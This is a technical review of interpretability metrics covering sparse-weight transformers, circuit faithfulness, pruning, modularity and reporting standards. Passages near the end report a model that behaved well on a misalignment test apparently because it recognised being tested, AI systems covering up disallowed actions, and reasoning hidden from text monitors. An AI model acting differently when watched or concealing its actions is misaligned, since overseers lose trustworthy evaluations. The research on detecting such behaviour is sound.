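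The measured size of a circuit also depends on whether nodes or edges are counted. If each of ten channels feeds all ten neurons in a dense network, the circuit has 20 nodes and 100 edges. If a sparse network has only a tenth of those weights, its circuit has the same 20 nodes but only 10 edges.

### Training with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the prediction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero at the end.

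Weight sparsity is different from the sparsity of a sparse autoencoder. Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defines activation sparsity as each feature being seldom active, circuit sparsity as most features not being connected to each other, and weight sparsity as most weights being zero. Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if the features are the network's neurons and channels. If features are spread over many neurons, they can still interact through many small paths.

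The test used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for the network's nodes. A node was a neuron, an attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the mask to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low, with each switched-off node fixed at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

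Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss, averaged over the tasks. Circuit size also depended on the search method. They got much larger circuits when they selected nodes by attribution scores instead of training a mask.

The 16-fold figure counts edges, so part of the reduction is automatic. An edge count is a reasonable measure of how much a researcher has to explain, but a lower count does not show that the behaviour depends on fewer parts.

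Some of the circuits had few nodes and edges, such as the one for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also tested the reverse ablation, removing only the circuits' nodes, and performance on the tasks fell severely.

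In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to produce frontier models.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

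Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. They therefore spent about a day working out the algorithm in each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. One circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two.

The circuit first detects opening brackets, whose embedding writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 then averages this signal over all tokens so far and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, to a single channel. A head in layer 4 makes the model predict two closing brackets only if this measure is above a threshold.

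An average is a poor way to count brackets because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, which should lead the model to choose a single bracket by mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should lead it to choose a double bracket by mistake.

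Both mistakes occurred, and the full model made the error on long lists too. The error varied with the value of the depth channel, as the explanation required. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long lists. This suggests that the weakness is not limited to sparse models, though it doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit.

A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because it would have failed if the models had handled long lists correctly. The circuit is more complicated than its diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without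 knowing the task in advance.

### A replication with warnings

In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with language models trained on simple stories. The models had to match a pronoun to a name, do the same when the sentence contained a second name, and choose between a full stop and a question mark. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the automatic reduction in edges can't explain the smaller circuits.

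Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full model does. Earlier work had found that masking alone can make image networks with random weights perform well, so a search might create a circuit instead of finding one. To test this, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No language model would complete the sentences that way, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed a smaller circuit, of about 10 nodes, for a similar loss. Even so, finding a 30-node circuit for a task is not evidence that the full network performs that task.

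Circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the network. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the earlier name. The pronoun circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that decide where it attends, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still succeeded because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was active for male names in the full model and for female names in the circuit.

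The last test used sentences with two names of the same gender. In the training sentences for the two-name task, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's, and the right pronoun matched the first name. A circuit could therefore use the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the second name. The second strategy gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. The full model got about 81 per cent of the test sentences right, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on the test sentences.

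This result is a serious problem for circuit size as a metric, because one could not tell the right circuits from the wrong ones by their loss on the training sentences. It does not refute the claim that sparse training helps. Drori attributes the failures to the pruning method, and suggests comparing sparse and dense models again with a method that finds faithful circuits. The circuits that failed were also found with zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation.

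### How pruning can shrink a circuit

Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. With mean ablation, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. Drori later thought the larger circuits might have been more faithful.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) is part of the reason that pruned circuits can be so small, because its rescaling amplifies a weak signal when the rest of the vector shrinks. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 unit to a vector in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the vector has length 100. After LayerNorm rescales the vector to length 1, its component in the answer's direction is 10/√(10² + 100²), or about 0.1. If a pruned circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes, and ablation shrinks the rest of the vector to length 5, that component becomes 1/√(1² + 5²), or about 0.2, so a tenth of the original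 signal has about twice the effect on the output.

Zero ablation probably strengthens this effect, because it removes each node's average contribution as well as its variation and so leaves a shorter vector. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's scale, circuits became much larger but not reliably more faithful. The new circuits did better on names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

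A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, replied with another remedy: ablate random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets that an adversary chooses to cause as much damage as possible. This addresses the problem that a search that can choose which of many nodes to remove can pick important nodes whose effects cancel. For example, removing two nodes that contribute +3 and −3 to an output leaves the output unchanged, so both appear irrelevant, but removing just one would reveal that it matters. The adversary also needs limits, because it could otherwise exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit. The researcher proposed making it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

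### Modularity as a graph cut

Weights can also be modular, meaning that connections are strong within clusters and weak between them. One might expect a modular network to handle different behaviours in different clusters, and so have smaller circuits that overlap less.

To measure modularity, researchers treat the network as a graph whose edges have the absolute values of the weights. An algorithm divides the nodes into clusters V₁, V₂ and so on, and the normalised cut is

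Σᵢ cut(Vᵢ) / vol(Vᵢ),

where cut(Vᵢ) is the total weight between cluster i and the rest of the network, and vol(Vᵢ) is the total weight attached to the cluster's nodes. Edges inside a cluster count twice in its volume because both ends are in it. A low value means that the clusters are well separated.

The cut needs a null baseline because a clustering algorithm will find some clusters even in random weights. Filan and colleagues introduced the comparison with shuffled weights. The modularity gap is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network. Suppose a graph has two clusters, each with an internal weight of 4, and a weight of 2 between them. Each cluster has a volume of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If shuffling spreads the same total weight evenly, half of it runs between the clusters and the cut is 5/10 + 5/10 = 1. The modularity gap is then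 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used this measure to test whether pruning simplifies DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to classify images. Zhang removed weights using Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input and deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each neuron. Two further rounds of training then restored some of the lost accuracy.

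For each MLP block, Zhang divided the graph into 12 clusters and compared it with 20 shuffled copies. The average gap between the graph and its copies rose from 0.27 in the dense network to 0.54 after pruning 70 per cent of the weights and 1.03 after pruning 90 per cent. The increase up to 70 per cent came from the positions of the surviving weights. When Zhang shuffled the weights only among those positions, the gap was 0.33 after pruning either 10 or 70 per cent.

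Even the largest gap is small in absolute terms. With 12 equal clusters and evenly spread weights, the cut would be 11, so a reduction of about 1 probably leaves most of the weight on connections between clusters.

### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

Zhang then tested whether the more modular networks also had simpler circuits. For each of 100 object classes, Zhang trained a mask to find the nodes needed to separate that class from all others. The design guarded against several problems that Drori had found. For example, circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions rather than the correct labels. Zhang also searched for circuits that implement a rule the network does not follow, treating images of one class as if they belonged to an unrelated one. The search found circuits that did this with 93 per cent accuracy on new images, using 19 per cent of the dense network's nodes.

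Zhang also stopped layer normalisation from amplifying weak signals by dividing by the larger of the full network's scale and the circuit's own. Zhang then compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size compared with dense (percentage points of nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | – |
| Dense, finetuned | 81.6% | 0.27 | +0.24 (0.01 to 0.49) |
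| 70% pruned, finetuned | 80.4% | 0.54 | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 61.5% | 1.03 | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) |

The dense network's circuits contained about 15 per cent of its nodes, and the pruned networks' circuits were slightly larger. The pruned networks' circuits also overlapped at least as much. In the dense network, 2.7 per cent of nodes belonged to the circuits of at least 90 of the 100 classes, compared with 3.1 per cent in one of the networks pruned by 90 per cent. The extra modularity in the weights therefore did not give each class its own part of the network.

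To test whether the masks had picked out relevant nodes, Zhang pruned 70 per cent of the weights without further training, then restored the deleted weights inside one class's dense circuit. Average accuracy on the class rose from 70 to 84 per cent. In a stricter comparison, restoring weights inside the circuit undid 94 per cent of the damage, while restoring an equal number of similar weights elsewhere undid 8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the circuits contain much of what each class depends on.

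The measured circuit sizes are less certain. Zhang reached the same fidelity with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes by doubling the penalty on circuit size, so the standard search was far from finding the smallest circuits. This affected dense and pruned networks about equally. Sorting the training images by class was a worse problem because it changed the comparison between dense and pruned networks. It made one heavily pruned network's circuits 6.1 points larger than the dense network's, compared with 1.5 points when the images were shuffled.

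Without the limit on normalisation, pruned circuits were smaller than dense ones on a subset of 20 classes, by 0.2 points at 70 per cent pruning and 2.3 points at 90 per cent, although neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The study is therefore good evidence that pruning does not greatly reduce circuit size, but weaker evidence that it makes circuits larger.

### Why edges and missing controls mislead

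An earlier version of Zhang's paper placed more emphasis on edge counts. Pruning 70 per cent of the weights reduced circuits from 32.4 to 12.9 per cent of the original network's edges, a factor of 2.5. But only 30 per cent of the edges remained after pruning, so the circuits used 43 per cent (12.9/30) of the available edges, a larger share than in the dense network. The earlier version warned that having fewer edges available explained part of the reduction.

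That version also reported that circuits grew from 29 to 42 per cent of the nodes, and concluded that pruning spreads the computation over more nodes. With the revised method, circuits grew by less than one percentage point. A separate test with linear probes found no spreading of class information at up to 70 per cent pruning.

The other important revision was the finetuned dense control. Pruned networks usually get extra training to recover their accuracy, and that training can change a metric even if nobody removes any weights. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy of the network the same extra training. Two of the measures show why this matters:

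| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability of neurons | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Insertion score of attribution maps | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |

Discriminability measures how well a neuron's activation separates one class from the others. Pruning seems to make neurons worse at this compared with the original network, but it makes them slightly better compared with the finetuned control. The insertion score measures how quickly the network becomes confident as researchers add pixels in the order an attribution map ranks them. Pruning appears to improve this score compared with the original network but worsen it compared with the control. Much of the apparent gain arose because finetuning raised the network's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89.

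Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, reported "sweet spots" at which pruned vision networks were more interpretable according to attribution methods. Zhang's figures suggest that any such gain should be compared with the gain in a dense network given the same extra training. In DeiT-III, this dense control had an insertion score of 0.708, so the scores of 0.702 to 0.706 for networks pruned by 10 to 50 per cent do not show a benefit from pruning.

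### Sparse from the start or pruned afterwards

Zhang and Gao and colleagues tested different treatments, so Zhang's result doesn't refute Gao's. DeiT-III had already learned to classify images with all its weights, and the short training after pruning did little to push it toward a different method. The OpenAI models learned under the limit on weights for most of their training. Spreading a concept over many neurons hurts such a model's performance, because the model has few connections with which to recover the concept.

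The networks also differ in how sparse they are. Each hidden neuron in DeiT-III has 768 inputs, of which about 230 remain after 70 per cent pruning and 77 after 90 per cent. A neuron that detects numbers in one of the OpenAI models has nine inputs. The studies also differ in the kind of data, the difficulty of the tasks and the unit of circuit size. Training a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, then measuring its circuits in nodes by Zhang's method, would show which of these differences matters.

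As an alternative to pruning existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a small translator between the two at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for the end of a line had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

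### Testing one weight at a time

Circuit size depends on the chosen task, and the same weight can do different things in different tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided choosing a task by examining when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, for example "the current token is a digit".

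To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function applies, and then only where it does not:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the function applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

The inverse uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the function does not apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3004. Restoring it only where the function applies lowers the loss to 2.3001, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.3003. The recovery is then 0.75 and the inverse is 0.25, so the score is 0.75, just enough to pass. A function could not apply to more than half of all positions, and one that picked half of them at random would score about 0.5.

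Many functions fitted only the text for which the language model had written them. The strictest test therefore required a weight to pass reliably over ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
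| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages are shares of the non-zero weights sampled from the MLP blocks. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which does not match the reliable rates of 9.6 and 15.0 per cent. Absolute rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

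Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. About 98 per cent of the sparse model's weights are zero, which leaves about 20 non-zero weights in every 1,000. Roughly 2 of those pass and 18 remain unexplained. In the dense model, all 1,000 are non-zero, of which 15 pass and 985 remain unexplained.

Measurement noise may explain part of the difference, because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect that noise can easily hide. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

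A passing score shows when a weight matters but doesn't show what it computes. The functions could also use only a few neighbouring tokens, and the choice of how many could determine whether a weight passed. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The same weight scored 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens.

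## Which metrics should a study report?

A score often depends on the settings used to compute it, so readers who don't know those settings can learn little from it. In an extreme case, the string-closing weight passed or failed depending on how many tokens the functions could use. Two position papers from 2026 propose rules for what researchers should disclose and how others should check it.

### Proposals for auditing

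*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a disagreement about small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example by working out which reordering of five objects results from two reorderings in a row. One peer-reviewed paper explained the networks with representation theory, which turns each reordering into a matrix. Another explained them with cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. A third paper showed that both explanations were partly right, but that the two papers' experimental methods had made their results incomparable.

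To prevent such cases, Lan and colleagues want guidelines that an outside auditor can check. Their examples pair a known pitfall with a test. Researchers who have shown only favourable examples should use random samples and report the negative cases. Those who claim that a latent represents a concept should measure its recall, because absorption can stop the latent from activating on some instances of the concept. Those who use patching should report results for several sets of prompts.

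These examples are deliberately general. Lan and colleagues expect better rules to emerge from an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticism. Such material is hard to find now. For instance, someone retested the circuit for indirect object identification with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but reported this in a forum comment. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and notify the claim's followers when someone refutes one of those assumptions.

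One precedent is MIAME, a list of the minimum information that biologists should report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The platform is untested, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they want the rules to be minimal and open to revision.

Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that words such as "circuit" and "mediator" imply causes, but an experiment identifies a cause only under certain assumptions. For indirect object identification, a causal claim requires assumptions that a large patching effect doesn't test: that the circuit contains every route by which the network finds the name, that patching doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant, and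 that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

They propose five rules for authors:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
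5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu audited 10 papers from four families of methods to show the need for these rules, and none had a section on such assumptions. In a second audit, two people coded each of 30 papers. Again they found no such section, and they judged that 19 to 26 papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, presented a good validation score as if it established the causal claim. By the stricter count, this applied to all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of seven on activation patching, a method whose failures other researchers had already publicised.

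The second audit is weak evidence. Its coders read only abstracts and metadata, which would hardly ever show a numbered section in the main text, so a count of zero out of 30 was almost guaranteed. They also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Disclosure matters regardless of these counts, because anyone who reads that a circuit "performs" a task needs to know whether the researchers checked for other routes.

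Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal language, which leaves room for researchers who see interpretability as engineering. They recognise that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, so they want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail.

### The case for practical tasks

Better reporting of structural scores would have limited value if those scores are the wrong target. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for the larger goal.

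Sparse autoencoders are the main argument for this change. Developers spent years improving their reconstruction and sparsity, hoping this would make them more useful. In 2025 the DeepMind team published negative results on downstream tasks, meaning practical uses outside the autoencoders' training objective. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders" (listed in Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability tools, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for lay readers, reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to use feature dictionaries for work such as lie detection.

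Simple methods have also produced useful results without a complete dictionary or a circuit. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. The model had scored 0 per cent on a test for misaligned behaviour, which looked suspiciously good. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, subtracting a single direction associated with awareness of being tested raised the score to 8 per cent.

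Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Its long-term aim had been to decompose networks into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports a shift towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its text might miss a problem. They increasingly need monitors that read activations.

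A safety team would judge such a monitor by how many harmful actions it catches and how many false alarms it raises. If a new dictionary improves agreement between seeds but the monitor built on it catches no more harmful actions, the team has no reason to adopt the dictionary. I think the pragmatic argument is right for choosing a tool, and performance on the task should take precedence over any structural score.

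### What success on a task leaves open

A task result still needs interpretation. Responding to the pragmatic view, Lan and colleagues argue that someone has to define what it means to steer a model well and check whether the benchmark resembles the situations in which people will use the model. A method that works on brittle test cases may fail elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, networks often answered correctly even when they were given only one of the two sentences, so they could not have been comparing them. Explanations can have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues also cite a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text. A monitor based on it could have passed every test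 on chats and then failed on web text.

An intervention can also succeed for more than one reason. In the Claude example, the rise from 0 to 8 per cent could mean that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test, or that the edit simply made it more careless. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by subtracting random directions of the same length, or by applying the original edit in situations that don't look like tests. The first explanation becomes more credible if the random edits have little effect and the original edit changes behaviour only where the model would otherwise suspect a test.

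*Balancing Rigor and Utility* accepts most of the pragmatic argument but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking their goal. The DeepMind post recommends that researchers attack their own proxies but doesn't specify who should do this or when.

Some practical problems also require a correct explanation. Lindsey lists investigations into the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations produce claims about why a model acted as it did. Such a claim could still be wrong even if the behaviour disappears after retraining, because retraining changes many things at once. These claims therefore need causal tests and disclosed assumptions, even if the team has no interest in reverse engineering for its own sake.

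### A reporting set

A dispute from October 2026 shows what can go wrong when figures are reported without their settings. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Enthusiastic readers compared this with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent for interpretable neurons, but Mowshowitz points out that the two figures are not directly comparable.

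The counting rule alone can greatly change how many meanings a neuron appears to have. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one concept with offshoots. An evaluator who requires one simple rule to cover every activation would call the same neuron polysemantic. Both counts can be useful, but readers can compare them only if they know the rule for grouping meanings.

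The choice of text also matters, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues. Goodfire also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. That figure is an average, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to the rare situations in which a model behaves unexpectedly, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

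The following table is based on the evidence in this report and is not an official standard. A study needs to report only the metrics in the rows that match its claims.

| Claim about | Metric | Settings to state | Null baseline | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | participation ratio, corrected for sample size; intrinsic dimension if the surface may be curved | layer, inputs and their number, scaling of neurons, eigenvalues or singular values | the untrained network; for the estimator, shapes of known dimension with the same sample size and noise | "few dimensions" taken to mean "easy to understand" |
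| Superposition | effective features per neuron; feature dimensionality if the features are known | dictionary size, sparsity penalty, scaling of activations, exact formula | the untrained network, with an autoencoder trained in the same way | an estimate taken as a literal count of features |
| Neuron alignment | score along the neuron axes minus score along rotated axes | concepts, matching threshold, rule for grouping meanings, activation function, optimiser | random rotations of the same layer | an aligned neuron assumed to have one clear meaning |
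| Similarity | bias-corrected CKA, with Procrustes distance and mean canonical correlation | inputs and their number, layers, batch size, estimator | the untrained networks, with agreement between seeds as a ceiling | a CKA of 0.9 read as "90 per cent of features shared" |
| Dictionary features | sae-probes and RAVEL, with explained variance, L0 and agreement between seeds | autoencoder design, dictionary size, training data, number of evaluations | frozen autoencoders, and the network's own neurons | good reconstruction taken as proof of the right features |
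| Circuits | faithfulness at several sizes, under at least two ablations, with a completeness test | nodes or edges, source of replacements, token positions, order of averaging, search method | random circuits of equal size, and a search for a rule the network doesn't follow | a sufficient circuit taken for the network's actual mechanism |
| Modularity | modularity gap, with circuit size in nodes at equal fidelity | construction of the graph, number of clusters, pruning and later training | shuffled weights, and a dense network with the same extra training | separate clusters of weights assumed to have separate functions |

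The row on dictionaries includes the network's own neurons because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found them to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. A study should therefore show that its dictionary has some advantage over them. A study that compares architectures should also report the number of seeds, each network's performance and any threshold it fixed in advance. A study that claims a method is useful should test it on a practical task against the simplest rival method, such as a prompt or a linear probe.

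### A specimen report

Suppose a team compares a dense transformer with one trained with 95 per cent of its weights set to zero. Before training, it registered the claim that the sparse design needs at least 20 per cent fewer nodes per circuit, averaged over ten tasks, at a faithfulness of 0.9. The claim covers two ablations: replacing activations with their averages, and replacing them with activations from another input. The team's report might read as follows:

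> We trained five seeds per design with the same data and number of steps. The average test loss was 2.31 for the dense design and 2.33 for the sparse one, within the registered limit of 0.05. To find circuits, we trained masks over nodes, ablated at all token positions, and tested each circuit on 500 new prompts. We averaged logit differences over prompts before calculating faithfulness. We used two null baselines. Random circuits of equal size had a faithfulness below 0.05, and circuits for a rule that the networks do not follow needed more than 280 nodes in both designs. We assume that a circuit works the same way inside the full network as it does alone. As a partial test, we ablated random halves of the nodes outside each circuit, and faithfulness stayed between 0.86 and 1.02. If the assumption is wrong, our counts describe circuits that can perform the tasks, not the ones the networks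 use. We did not register the last two measures, participation ratio and neuron alignment. We calculated the corrected participation ratio of the middle layer from 10,000 inputs, and it was about 240 in both designs before training. Neuron alignment is the share of neurons that match one of 500 concepts, minus the share that match after random rotation.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Difference (95% interval) |
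|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per circuit, average activations | 120 | 84 | −36 (−50 to −22) |
| Nodes per circuit, activations from another input | 150 | 138 | −12 (−31 to 7) |
| Participation ratio | 62 | 91 | 29 (20 to 38) |
| Neuron alignment | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) |

When ablation uses average activations, the sparse design's circuits are 30 per cent smaller, more than the registered 20 per cent, and the interval excludes zero. When it uses activations from another input, they are 8 per cent smaller, and the interval includes both no reduction and the 30-node reduction needed to reach 20 per cent. Because the claim covered both ablations, the verdict is "unresolved". The team can report smaller circuits under one ablation, but it should not claim that sparse networks are more interpretable.

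The other two measures don't support the claim either. The sparse networks' neurons match the chosen concepts more often, but this only suggests a hypothesis to test in the next experiment. Their activations also occupy more dimensions, which could make the networks easier or harder to interpret.

### Why one combined score would mislead

If the team merged these results into one interpretability score, the same networks would rank differently depending on how the measures were weighted and whether more or fewer dimensions counted as better. For example, the sparse design has 30 per cent fewer nodes per circuit under the first ablation and 47 per cent more dimensions by participation ratio. If fewer dimensions count as better and both measures have equal weight, the sparse design scores 17 points lower. Doubling the weight on circuit size puts it 13 points ahead. If more dimensions count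 as better, as they do for researchers who worry about collapsed representations, it is 77 points ahead with equal weights.

Averaging the two circuit results would also hide the difference between them. The effect is clear under one ablation and uncertain under the other, so the next step should be to find out why the ablations differ. A reader who saw only the average reduction of 19 per cent, which looks like a near miss, might train more networks instead.

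In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, two autoencoders improved on sparse probing during training but got worse on spurious correlation removal. An average of the two scores could have stayed flat, and then nobody would have had a reason to investigate the metric that turned out to be faulty.

A developer who has to choose one network can still rank the candidates on a measure chosen beforehand to suit the intended use. That might be circuit size if the developer wants to trace individual behaviours, or the monitor's detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms if they are building a monitor.
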